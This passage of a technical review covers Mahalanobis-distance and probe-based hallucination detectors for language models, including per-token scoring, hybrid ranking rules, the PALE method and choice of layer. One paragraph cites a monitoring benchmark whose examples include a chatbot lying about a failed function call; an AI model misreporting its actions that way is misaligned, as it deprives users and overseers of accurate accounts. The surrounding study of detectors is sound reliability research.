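The state at the end of the question can reflect whether the model is likely to get the question right, even though it contains nothing about the answer the model goes on to write. In Orgad and colleagues' results, its score was within 0.05 of the last response token's on all three datasets for Mistral, and 0.04 to 0.10 lower for Llama.

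*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) tested reading hidden states before and after the answer on three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions). The method inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input and trains them together with a linear probe, while the model stays fixed. The vectors change the hidden states that the probe receives.

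This method, applied before the answer, beat an ordinary linear probe applied after the answer in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. This shows that a useful warning is available before the model has written anything, but not that the earlier position is better, because the comparison also changes the detector. When both detectors were applied after the answer, the added vectors raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.76 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

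The hidden state at the end of the question is the same whatever answer follows, so a score taken there cannot separate correct from wrong answers to the same question. If the model gets a question right six times out of ten, all ten answers receive the same score. Mahalanobis distance at this position would measure how unusual the question is, which is close to the method's original use.

Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, gave three Llama 2 models questions from TruthfulQA, each followed by either a correct or a false answer. Without training a probe, they measured the cosine similarity between the final-layer states at the end of the question and the end of the answer. Correct answers changed the state more, on average, than false ones did.

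The comparison point here is the question's own state, not a set of good answers, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that errors lie far away. The models also didn't write these answers. Correct and false answers differ in wording, as in "Nothing happens" and "You grow watermelons in your stomach", so some of the effect may reflect wording rather than truth.

### What a distance score might gain

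In the idealised 20-token response from the discussion of averaging, one wrong token's displacement added 400 to its own MD, which raised the per-token average by about one standard deviation. A detector that reads only that token gets a rise of about 4.4 standard deviations, because the standard deviation of MD across ordinary single tokens is about 91.

Because MD is a squared distance, a last token that keeps a fraction $r$ of the displacement has its score raised by $400r^2$. If half remains, the rise is 100, or 1.1 standard deviations. If a quarter remains, it is only 25, or 0.3. To match the per-token average, the last token needs to keep about 47% of the displacement, or more if the tokens in between are displaced too, since they would also raise the average.

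These figures assume that the detector's covariance is well estimated, which is optimistic for any method that takes only one vector from each reference response. Exact-answer tokens also provide too few vectors for a good estimate. They are often names, dates and numbers, so a large distance might mean only that a correct answer contains a rare name.

No published study appears to compare last-token and per-token Mahalanobis scores on the same hallucination data. Vazhentsev and colleagues compare per-token scores with mean-pooled ones, but not with last-token ones. The closest test is in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which covers the detection of unfamiliar kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as a chatbot lying about a failed function call. Feng and colleagues computed one Mahalanobis distance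 per conversation from the average of the token vectors, their maximum or the last token. The last token of a guard model, a model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, worked best.

That result favours the last token over the average, but it may not carry over to hallucinations. Fine-tuning a model to judge whole conversations could concentrate the relevant information at the end, and ordinary chatbots don't have this training. The experiment also did not score tokens individually.

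Of the unsupervised methods that Wang and colleagues tested, local intrinsic dimension is probably the most similar to a density score. It estimates how many dimensions the hidden states around a given one fill. Moving from the last token to the end of the first sentence raised its mean AUROC on Llama-Instruct from 0.53 to 0.58, while the trained probe's rose from 0.73 to 0.88. A better position may therefore help a distance score far less than it helps a probe.

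## How are Mahalanobis distances scored token by token, and what do they gain?

Per-token scoring computes a Mahalanobis distance (MD) for each token and averages the distances, instead of averaging the tokens' vectors first. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that this change, together with a reference set built only from good responses, makes MD useful on tasks where averaging the vectors gave results close to chance. With a regression over layers, per-token MD also outperforms sequence probability on most long answers. On short factual answers, the distances alone still do worse than sequence probability, so the best versions of the method use both.

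### From tokens to a score

The user needs a set of training prompts and a way to grade the model's responses, such as reference answers, human reviewers or a larger model. The procedure is:

1. Have the model answer every training prompt, and record each generated token's hidden state at every layer.
2. Grade the responses and discard those below a quality threshold.
3. At each layer, pool the tokens of the remaining responses and estimate one mean and one covariance from them.
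4. For a new response, compute the MD of every token at every layer.
5. At each layer, average the distances over the response's $N$ tokens.

The result is the average token-level Mahalanobis distance, or ATMD:

$$\mathrm{ATMD}_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{MD}_l(h_i).$$

The relative version, ATRMD, also measures each token's distance to a background set and subtracts it. The background set consists of all the tokens the model generates for prompts from another dataset, with no quality filter.

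For example, suppose the reference tokens have covariance diag(4,1), the background tokens have covariance diag(4,4), and both means are (0,0). A three-token response then scores as follows.

| Token | Distance to reference | Distance to background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,2) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| (4,1) | 5 | 4.25 | 0.75 |
| Average | 3.33 | 2.08 | 1.25 |

ATMD is 3.33 and ATRMD is 1.25. The token at (4,1) has the highest MD because it lies far out horizontally, but the background spreads as widely as the reference in that direction, so (0,2) has the highest relative score. Averaging the vectors first would give (2,1), whose distance to the reference is only 2. The other 1.33 in ATMD comes from the spread of the token vectors around their average.

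Averaging distances also removes much of the length problem that affects averaged vectors. If tokens were independent Gaussian draws in 4,096 dimensions, the expected ATMD would be 4,096 at any length. The standard deviation would fall from about 91 for a one-token answer to about 9 for a hundred-token answer, so short answers would tend to fill both ends of the ranking.

Averaging still dilutes a single bad token. In the earlier 20-token calculation, an error that added 400 to one token's MD raised the average by about one standard deviation. Using the highest token score instead would preserve more of the error. Across ordinary 20-token responses, that maximum would average about 4,265 with a standard deviation of about 48, while the bad token would average about 4,496, nearly five standard deviations higher. Vazhentsev and colleagues report only averages. Real hidden states have heavier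 tails than a Gaussian, so a maximum might mostly pick out rare but correct tokens.

### Keeping only good responses

In text classification, the natural reference set is the classifier's training data. Developers of large language models seldom publish their training data, and a model may perform badly on parts of it anyway. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore use the model's successful responses. On SciQ, CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8k, they keep the responses that exactly match the reference answer. On the other six datasets, they keep those with an AlignScore above 0.3.

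This filter improved ATMD and ATRMD throughout, most of all on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. The exact threshold mattered much less. In tests of the full supervised method, 0.3 was clearly better only on MedQUAD. Vazhentsev and colleagues explain that a threshold of 0.1 admits wrong responses, while 0.8 excludes some correct ones.

The filter accepts or rejects whole responses, so it can't keep every bad token out. If the biography of Ruth Ellery passed, the wrong year "1931" would enter the reference set as an example of good output. Rejecting the biography would also exclude its correct tokens. ATMD needs labelled data for this filter, even though it fits no weights to the labels.

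A variant in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) also uses the rejected material, measuring each token's distance to a set of correct predictions and to a set of incorrect ones. It computes these distances from derived token features instead of raw hidden states and combines them with the model's confidence. A good reason to try this is that, if both sets are Gaussian, the difference between the two distances equals, up to a constant, twice the logarithm of how much more likely the token is under the incorrect set than under the correct one. ATRMD also subtracts one distance from another, but its background set is general output, so its score measures how much a token differs from ordinary output, which is only indirectly related to error.

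### Combining the layers

Scoring every layer gives 32 values per response for Llama 3.1 8B. The supervised versions, SATMD and SATRMD, reduce these to a single score with a linear regression.

The user splits the training prompts into two parts and estimates the reference means and covariances from the first. Using responses from the second part, the user then trains the regression to predict quality from the layer scores. Finally, the user re-estimates the means and covariances from both parts together.

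The split matters because an estimated covariance fits the vectors used to estimate it too closely. With 20,000 Gaussian reference vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the average MD would be about 4,096 for those vectors but about 5,150 for new vectors from the same distribution. A regression trained on the reference responses would therefore learn from distances that are too small.

The final re-estimation changes the scale again, to about 4,560 for new vectors if the reference set doubles. This should barely change the ranking, because a shift common to all responses only adds a constant to a linear model's output. However, a user who wants a fixed alarm threshold should set it after this step.

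Neighbouring layers give highly correlated scores, which makes a regression prone to overfitting. If layers 15 and 16 score almost identically, weights of 50 and −49 fit the training data about as well as 0.5 and 0.5, but they magnify tiny differences between the two layers. Vazhentsev and colleagues first apply principal component analysis, which replaces the layer scores with ten weighted combinations $z_1,\dots,z_{10}$ that retain as much of their variation as possible. The supervised score is then

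$$U = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{10}\beta_k z_k ,$$

with the weights $\beta_k$ fitted to predict the negative of the quality grade. Ten or twenty components worked best on most datasets, and results barely changed beyond five. Two components were slightly better on CNN/DailyMail and TruthfulQA.

The regression can give a layer a negative weight, so that a smaller distance counts as a sign of error. So a good SATRMD result shows that the distances help predict errors, but not that errors lie farther from the reference set.

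### Adding sequence probability

The simpler way to include sequence probability is to add it to the regression as an eleventh feature. Vazhentsev and colleagues call the resulting methods SATMD+MSP and SATRMD+MSP, where MSP stands for maximum sequence probability.

The other way is hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ), a rule that first appeared in 2023 for text classifiers. It relies on sequence probability when a response looks familiar and brings in the density score when it doesn't. Let $U_1$ be one minus the sequence probability and $U_2$ the supervised density score. A response is "near" if $U_2$ is below one threshold, and "improbable" if $U_1$ is above another. Then

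$$U_{\mathrm{HUQ}} = \begin{cases} R(U_1,\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{near}}) & \text{near and probable}\\ R(U_1,\mathcal{T}_2) & \text{near but improbable}\\ (1-\alpha)\,R(U_2,\mathcal{T}_2)+\alpha\,R(U_1,\mathcal{T}_2) & \text{not near.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_2$ is the second part of the training data, $\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{near}}$ contains the near responses in $\mathcal{T}_2$, and $R(u,\mathcal{T})$ is the rank of $u$ among the scores in $\mathcal{T}$. The user tunes both thresholds and $\alpha$ on $\mathcal{T}_2$. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that the method uses ranks because probability-based scores and Mahalanobis distances have different scales and distributions, so averaging the raw values makes no sense.

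Suppose $\mathcal{T}_2$ has 1,000 responses, 600 of them near. A near and probable response that ranks 120th among the 600 scores 120. A near but improbable response that ranks 850th among all 1,000 scores 850. A distant response with a density rank of 900 and a probability rank of 300 scores 600 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, so it is rated less suspicious than the near but improbable one. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) points out this kind of ordering and proposes a modified rule, HUQ-2, that uses squared ranks.

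HUQ scores can also end up depending on only one of the two inputs. On MedQUAD with Gemma, the hybrid of SATMD and sequence probability had almost exactly the same PRR as sequence probability alone (−0.07 with AlignScore as the quality measure). On CNN/DailyMail with Gemma, HUQ-SATRMD matched SATRMD to three decimal places. Tuning apparently pushed the thresholds or $\alpha$ to an extreme.

### Results on eleven datasets

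Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three summarisation and eight question-answering datasets, with up to 2,000 test items each. In these tests, they trained the detector on the same dataset that the test items came from. The supervised methods perform worse when tested on a dataset they weren't trained on.

The table gives PRR for Llama and then Gemma. Quality is measured by accuracy on GSM8k and MMLU, and by AlignScore on the other datasets. These PRRs cover the whole rejection curve, so they aren't comparable with Vashurin and colleagues' figures, which stop at 50% rejection.

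| Dataset | Sequence probability | SATRMD | SATRMD+MSP | HUQ-SATRMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | −0.13 / −0.14 | 0.18 / 0.24 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.19 / 0.25 |
| SamSum | 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.41 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.32 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.00 / 0.06 | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| PubMedQA | −0.01 / −0.21 | 0.21 / 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.21 / 0.30 |
| MedQUAD | 0.36 / −0.07 | 0.56 / 0.48 | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
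| TruthfulQA | 0.28 / 0.19 | 0.25 / 0.29 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.31 / 0.26 |
| GSM8k | 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.53 |
| CoQA | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.45 / 0.52 |
| SciQ | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.54 / 0.59 | 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| TriviaQA | 0.69 / 0.77 | 0.39 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
| MMLU | 0.41 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.76 |
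| Mean | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.41 / 0.44 |

Vazhentsev and colleagues also rank fourteen methods on each dataset and average the ranks, so a method that was best on every dataset would score 1. On Llama, SATRMD+MSP had a mean rank of 2.94 and HUQ-SATRMD 3.44. The best of the other methods was SAPLMA, a small neural network that takes the middle layer as input, at 5.50. Sequence probability had a mean rank of 7.81. These four methods ranked in the same order on Gemma.

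Mean rank is somewhat biased towards the density methods because it counts five datasets twice, once with AlignScore and once with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. All five are summarisation or long-answer datasets, where sequence probability tends to perform poorly.

Some of SATRMD's lead on long answers also comes from comparing it with sequence probability, a weak baseline there because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens and so penalises length. On PubMedQA with Gemma, graded by ROUGE-L, sequence probability had a PRR of −0.53. Perplexity, which uses the same token probabilities but corrects for length, reached 0.56, slightly above SATRMD's 0.54. When the answers were graded by AlignScore instead, SATRMD scored 0.30 and perplexity 0.20.

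The density methods fail most clearly on CNN/DailyMail. On Llama, perplexity scored 0.24 with AlignScore grades, compared with 0.02 for SATRMD+MSP and 0.05 for HUQ-SATRMD. On Gemma, the density methods scored about 0.06 and semantic entropy scored 0.13.

### What each part adds

The token-level score beats mean-pooled Mahalanobis distance even without regression or sequence probability, but the MMLU results suggest that much of the gain comes from filtering for good responses. Vazhentsev and colleagues capped MMLU answers at three tokens, so averaging loses little information there, yet the token-level score still did better.

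Even with the regression, SATMD and SATRMD often do only about as well as the best single layer, usually a middle one, though they sometimes do better. The regression is still useful because a user can't identify the best layer without labelled data, and the regression uses the labels to avoid having to choose one.

Subtracting the background raises the mean PRR of the supervised score from 0.32 to 0.35 on Llama and from 0.33 to 0.37 on Gemma. The individual results are mixed, although Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all supervised variants. On Gemma, plain SATMD was better on GSM8k (0.68 against 0.55) and MMLU (0.66 against 0.54). With sequence probability added, the plain version also had a slightly better mean rank on Llama (2.50 against 2.56).

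Adding sequence probability as a feature raises SATRMD's score by another 0.09 on Llama and 0.10 on Gemma. These gains are about as large as SATRMD's lead over sequence probability, or larger. They come largely from tasks where the density score was weak. On TriviaQA with Llama, the added feature raises SATRMD from 0.39 to 0.70, but sequence probability alone already scored 0.69.

Averaged over CoQA, SciQ and TriviaQA, neither combination beats sequence probability by more than about 0.01 on either model. The distances therefore add almost nothing on average for a user who only needs to check short factual answers, although HUQ-SATRMD does add 0.07 on SciQ with Llama. On XSum and PubMedQA, by contrast, sequence probability is below chance, and nearly all of the useful ranking comes from the density score.

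The best case for combining SATRMD with sequence probability is MMLU on Llama. SATRMD had 0.50, sequence probability had 0.41, and together they reached 0.82, so each must have caught errors that the other missed. On Gemma the combination was no better than sequence probability alone. The regression that combines them can also do much worse than either score alone. With the plain version, SATMD, on Gemma's MMLU answers, SATMD had 0.66 and sequence probability had 0.78, but the regression using both had only 0.32.

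### An independent re-test

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, repeated the in-domain comparison with the same two models and 1,800 training examples per dataset. They graded answers with AlignScore on three datasets with short answers (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA) and three with longer ones (XSum, PubMedQA and CNN/DailyMail). The table compares their average PRRs on Llama with the original results averaged over the same datasets.

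| Method | Short, original | Short, re-test | Long, original | Long, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| SATRMD | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| SATRMD+MSP | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

The density methods score slightly better in the re-test than in the original study, but the SAPLMA probe's score roughly doubles. On CoQA, its PRR rises from 0.08 to 0.52. The density methods therefore no longer lead on Llama, and on longer answers their PRR is only about half the probe's. On Gemma, the probe also leads on longer answers, with 0.32 against 0.21 for SATRMD+MSP. On short answers it scores 0.58, below sequence probability at 0.64 and the combinations at 0.64 and 0.65.

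It is unclear why the two versions of the probe differ so much, but token position is unlikely to be the reason. Stacey and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the response, and when they trained the probe on the last response token instead, the in-domain PRR, averaged over both models, fell only from 0.58 to 0.57.

The re-test's version of the probe is probably more trustworthy, since a bad baseline is easier to produce by accident than a good one. If so, the original study's claim that its method beats supervised probes doesn't hold in general.

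### Data and running costs

The main burden is collecting labelled data. With 200 to 500 training responses, Vazhentsev and colleagues got results only slightly worse than with the full 2,000 to 5,000, except on SamSum and MedQUAD. Fewer than 200 were enough to beat sequence probability clearly on MedQUAD, GSM8k and MMLU. They describe these numbers as sizes of the regression's training set, so the test may not show how few responses are enough to estimate the covariances.

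When answers are short, even per-token scoring has few reference vectors. With a cap of three tokens, 5,000 MMLU responses yield at most 15,000 vectors, which isn't many for 4,096 dimensions. Removing the wrong answers and setting some data aside for the split reduces that number further.

The method adds little run time. HUQ-SATRMD added 5.3% to the time Llama took to generate an answer, and SATRMD+MSP added 7.6%. Methods that sample five answers added between 315% for lexical similarity and 700% for SAR, which weights tokens by their relevance to the meaning. SAPLMA added the least, at 0.04%.

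Counting the arithmetic suggests that these figures are plausible. One distance at one layer takes about 4,096², or 17 million, multiplications. Using two reference sets at 32 layers takes about 1.1 billion per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for the model itself. The detector can also process all the tokens at once, while the model has to generate them one by one. Memory may be a bigger concern, because the 64 inverse covariance matrices take up about 4.3 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. Plain ATMD at a single layer needs only one matrix, of about 67 megabytes.

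## Do middle or final layers give the better density score?

Per-token scores usually work best in the middle layers and mean-pooled scores at the final layer, though most mean-pooled scores are too weak to use even there. The best "middle" layer can be a third of the way through the model or nearly nine-tenths, depending on the detector and the dataset, so a user still has to pick a layer or combine several.

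### What moving up a layer can change

Hidden states at different layers can differ greatly in overall size, which would distort a comparison of ordinary distances. Mahalanobis distance (MD) is immune to this. Suppose a layer did nothing except apply the same invertible matrix $A$ and the same shift $b$ to every vector, so that $h' = Ah + b$. The reference mean becomes $A\mu + b$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^{\top}$, which gives

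$$(h'-\mu')^{\top}(A\Sigma A^{\top})^{-1}(h'-\mu') = (h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu).$$

Rotating, stretching or shifting all the vectors in the same way therefore leaves every distance unchanged. The score can change from one layer to the next only because attention brings in information from other tokens or because the layer's computation is non-linear. If a detector works at layer 15 and fails at layer 32, the vectors are arranged differently relative to the reference set at the two layers.

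### The same answers at every layer

The most direct evidence comes from Vazhentsev and colleagues, who computed the density scores at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The average token-level distance (ATMD) did best in the middle layers, except on SamSum and MMLU with Gemma, where the last layer was best. Mean-pooled scores usually did better at the last layer than at earlier layers.

The per-token half of this result is stronger than the mean-pooled half because per-token scores rank answers usefully. Mean-pooled scores had a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) near or below zero on most datasets, and when PRR stays around zero, some layer will still score highest whether or not the choice of layer matters.

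The final layer's closeness to the model's output does not seem enough to explain the MMLU exception. The final hidden state determines sequence probability, which is a very good guide on Gemma's MMLU answers. But sequence probability does just as well on Gemma's TriviaQA answers, where the middle layers gave the best distances.

### PALE: distances to true and false answers

A second layer comparison comes from a detector with a different design. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, propose PALE, which compares an answer with a set of truthful answers and a set of hallucinated ones:

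1. For each training question, prompt a strong model for a truthful answer and, separately, for a plausible false one. The main experiments use Claude, with a further prompt to filter the results.
2. Run the questions and answers through the model under test and record one vector for each pair.
3. For each set, compute the mean and the five directions in which the vectors vary most.
4. Measure a new answer's distance to both sets and take the difference.

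A covariance matrix cut down to five directions has no ordinary inverse, so the natural reading is that each distance uses only those five:

$$D(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{\left(v_j^{\top}(z-\mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $z$ is the answer's vector, $v_j$ is the $j$-th direction and $\lambda_j$ is the variance along it.

Under a Gaussian, the truncated distance $D$ averages 5 with a standard deviation of about 3.2, while the full distance averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. A vector five standard deviations out along one of the five directions adds about 25 points to either distance, which is nearly eight standard deviations of $D$ but only about a quarter of one for the full distance. However, $D$ ignores the other 4,091 directions. Truncation also solves the shortage of reference vectors. TruthfulQA leaves about 613 questions for building the sets, which is far too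 few to estimate a 4,096-dimensional covariance but plenty for five directions.

However, the two sets needn't share the same five directions. If an answer shifts along a direction that belongs only to the hallucinated set, it moves away from that set but no further from the truthful one. It then scores as more truthful, even if the shift is unrelated to truth.

Li and colleagues say the method needs no additional human annotation. The user doesn't have to grade the model's own outputs, but still needs questions with known answers because the prompt for false answers contains the correct answer.

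### PALE's results

The table gives AUROC for PALE, HaloScope and the best of the ten other baselines. HaloScope is an earlier detector that looks for a hallucination-related subspace in the hidden states of unlabelled answers. TyDi QA is a multilingual question-answering dataset.

| Dataset | Llama | OPT 6.7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.73 / 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.74 / 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.73 / 0.74 |
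| TriviaQA | 0.80 / 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.71 / 0.72 |
| CoQA | 0.58 / 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.71 / 0.68 |
| TyDi QA | 0.85 / 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.68 / 0.66 |

PALE scored best in ten of the twelve cases, and both exceptions were on Llama. On TruthfulQA, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.82, although this method scored close to chance on the other three datasets. On CoQA, six baselines beat PALE, including perplexity at 0.70.

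Some of the leads are small for the amount of data. A quarter of TruthfulQA is about 204 questions, and if half the answers were wrong, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.73 would be about 0.035. PALE's lead of 0.03 over HaloScope on Llama is smaller than that error, while its lead of 0.10 on Qwen is more convincing. The 6.55% margin in the abstract matches PALE's average lead over HaloScope on TruthfulQA across the three models.

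The results also depend on how answers are labelled. In the main results, an answer counts as truthful if its wording is similar enough to the reference answer. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, perplexity's detection score on Llama's TyDi QA answers fell from 0.79 to 0.53, while PALE's fell only from 0.85 to 0.81.

Including hallucinated answers improves detection. On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues report that using both truthful and hallucinated answers raises AUROC by an average of 11.7% over the truthful set alone and 39.0% over the hallucinated set alone. Going by the 11.7% gain, the truthful-only version, which is close to an ordinary Mahalanobis distance, would have an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.66 on Llama.

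### Three inconsistencies in the description

The method section describes averaging the token vectors of an answer, but the settings section describes using the last token's hidden state. The published text doesn't make clear which one produced the results.

The printed score also has the wrong sign for how the text interprets it. The formula is the distance to the hallucinated set minus the distance to the truthful set, but the text treats a high value as a sign of hallucination. Suppose an answer is at distance 1 from the truthful set and 9 from the hallucinated one. Its score is 8, which would mark it as a likely hallucination even though it lies much closer to the truthful set. Worked examples in the extended version match the text's interpretation, not the formula. The correct answer to a question about a company's headquarters scores −0.21, and two wrong ones score 0.56 and 0.74. Anyone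 implementing PALE should therefore probably reverse the subtraction. Using the formula as printed would turn an AUROC of 0.73 into 0.27, so the mistake would be easy to notice.

Li and colleagues also appear to misname the model. They call it "LLaMA-3.1-chat" and list versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but Llama 3.1 came out with 8, 70 and 405 billion. Llama 2 does have 7- and 13-billion versions, and the paper cites the Llama 2 report, so the experiments most likely used Llama 2. All three problems remain in the version published at the AAAI conference.

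The appendix tunes the alarm threshold by plotting AUROC against it and picking the threshold with the highest AUROC. This is odd because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so the threshold can't affect it.

### What PALE adds on layers

On the Llama model, PALE's performance rose from the first layer to about the eleventh and then declined. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, so the peak is about a third of the way up in either case.

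This result may or may not agree with Vazhentsev and colleagues, because it is unclear which readout PALE uses. If PALE uses the last token, there is no conflict, because they didn't test last-token distances. If it uses averages, PALE is a counterexample to the finding that averaged vectors do best at the final layer. PALE's limit of five directions might then explain the difference. At any layer, a full distance on averaged vectors includes thousands of badly estimated directions, which could hide a signal that is visible in PALE's shorter sum. Computing both kinds of distance for both readouts at every layer would resolve this, with no need for new answers or labels.

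HaloScope follows a similar pattern, with performance rising up to roughly layers 8 to 14 and then falling, according to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025). It projects each answer's vector onto a few dominant directions and gives more weight to those with large singular values, which are the high-variance ones, whereas Mahalanobis distance (MD) divides by the variance. Both methods perform best at early-middle layers despite this difference, which is mild evidence that the location of the peak doesn't depend on the exact formula.

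Layer choice matters little for some scores. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) tests a detector that measures the statistical dependence between the hidden states of the input and output. On SQuAD and Natural Questions, its performance barely changed across all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B and all 42 of Gemma-2-9B, with a slight peak near the middle. The detector compares an answer with its own prompt and needs no reference set. Layer choice may matter less here because an answer's relation to its prompt persists through the model, while its position relative to other answers does not.

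Trained detectors tend to perform best at later layers. *DRIFT* (2026) trains a separate detector on each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and finds the best AUROC, 0.877, near layer 20 of 28 on a set of web questions. Mrykhin and Malykh report a median best layer of 19 out of 28 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 25 out of 36 for the middle one. For the largest, it was 53 out of 64 before the answer and 57 after it. They suggest counting layers back from the end, since the best layer was 7 to 11 layers from the end in all three models, while its relative depth varied from 0.68 to 0.89.

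That rule looks less stable when their results are split by dataset. When the detector read the state after the answer, the median best layer was 15 layers from the end for TriviaQA, 9 for GSM8K and only 3 for MedQA. A layer chosen on trivia questions would be far from the best one for medical exams. The later peaks also don't show that the best layer differs between distance scores and trained detectors, because these studies use different models from the density studies.

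### Fixing one layer

Using the middle layer without testing others requires the fewest resources. Choosing the layer this way takes no labels, although filtering the reference set still requires them, and the detector stores only one covariance matrix for each reference set. Vazhentsev and colleagues take this approach for two of their baselines, EigenScore and the SAPLMA probe, following the papers that introduced them.

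The middle layer can perform worse than the best layer. With ATMD on Gemma's MMLU answers, for example, the last layer performs best. A user without labelled answers also can't measure the difference.

### Choosing a layer with labelled answers

With some labelled answers, a user can compute the score at every layer and keep the layer whose score ranks those answers best. The search requires computing 32 sets of distances once, one per layer. After that, the detector takes no more compute than one with a fixed layer. Wang and colleagues try to choose the layer without labels.

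The layer must be chosen on different labelled answers from those used to report the result. Suppose all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.60 and the test set has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. The standard error at each layer is about 0.04. If the sampling errors at different layers were independent, the best layer would score about 0.68 on average by chance.

In practice the same answers go through every layer, so the layers' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the layer that came out best by luck would average about 0.63. With 2,000 answers, the inflation would shrink to less than 0.01. Choosing the layer on test data is therefore a serious problem for small datasets such as TruthfulQA and a minor one for large datasets. Li and colleagues report tuning their settings on a validation set but don't say which layer produced their main results.

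Searching over attention heads instead of layers makes the problem worse. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) scores answers by the distance between the hidden states of the prompt and those of the response, using the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. The heads that separated the training examples best gave better detection than whole-layer vectors, and the paper suggests that the signal becomes "blurred" at the level of the layer. But a 32-layer model with 32 heads per layer has 1,024 heads to choose from. In the example with 200 answers and independent errors, the luckiest of 1,024 equally good heads would score about 0.73. The paper chooses its heads on training data, so this luck doesn't inflate the test score.

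### Combining layers

The simplest combination is a weighted sum of the distances, $\sum_l \alpha_l\,\mathrm{MD}_l$. In the original work on image classifiers, Lee's group learned the weights from validation examples. The pytorch-ood implementation, *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mmahalanobis*, requires the user to set them by hand.

Weighting all layers equally is a poor default if only some are informative. Suppose the scores at any two layers have a correlation of 0.9, and wrong answers score $\delta$ standard deviations higher at each informative layer. If all 32 layers are informative, averaging them improves the separation by only 5% over a single layer, because their noise is nearly the same. If only eight are informative, averaging all 32 gives a separation of about $0.26\,\delta$, compared with $\delta$ for any one of those eight alone.

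With fitted weights, a layer that carries no information about errors can still improve the detector, which is impossible if the user keeps only the best layer. Suppose one layer is informative, the other is not, and their scores again have a correlation of 0.9. Subtracting the uninformative layer's score from the informative one's keeps the whole signal and cancels most of the shared noise. The standard deviation falls to 0.45, and the separation rises to about $2.2\,\delta$. For $\delta = 0.5$ and Gaussian scores, this raises the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.79.

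The regression that Vazhentsev and colleagues fit to all the layers could in principle find such differences. But the difference between two highly correlated layers varies little, so reducing the data to ten principal components may discard it. In the two-layer example, the sum accounts for 95% of the variance and the difference for 5%. Losing these differences may explain why the regression often only matches the best single layer.

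The regression's result is better than it sounds because the comparison favors the single layer. Vazhentsev and colleagues appear to choose that layer by its performance on the evaluation data, while the regression learns its weights from separate training answers.

The regression needs the most computation of these options, since the detector must compute distances at all 32 layers for every new answer. It also stores 32 times as many covariance matrices as a single-layer detector. A user with a few hundred labelled answers could fit the regression and choose the best single layer on the same answers, then compare the two on a held-out set. If they perform about equally well, the single-layer detector is the better choice because it is much smaller.

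## Why might the signal peak before the final layer, and can that layer be found without labels?

Middle layers may do best because they represent what the text means, while later layers increasingly serve to predict the next word. Several studies support parts of this explanation, but none shows that it accounts for the peak in Mahalanobis distance (MD) scores. A rule called FEPoID can find a good layer for trained probes without labels. On question answering, it usually beats the best alternative by less than 0.01 AUROC, and no published study appears to have tested it on MD.

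### Meaning first, next word later

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, trained small classifiers on the hidden states at each layer of five models. Some classifiers had to detect scrambled word order or a word that made no sense in its sentence. Accuracy on such tasks generally levelled off within a band of layers that started around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and had mostly ended by layer 20, but in one model, OPT, it ran from layer 17 to layer 23.

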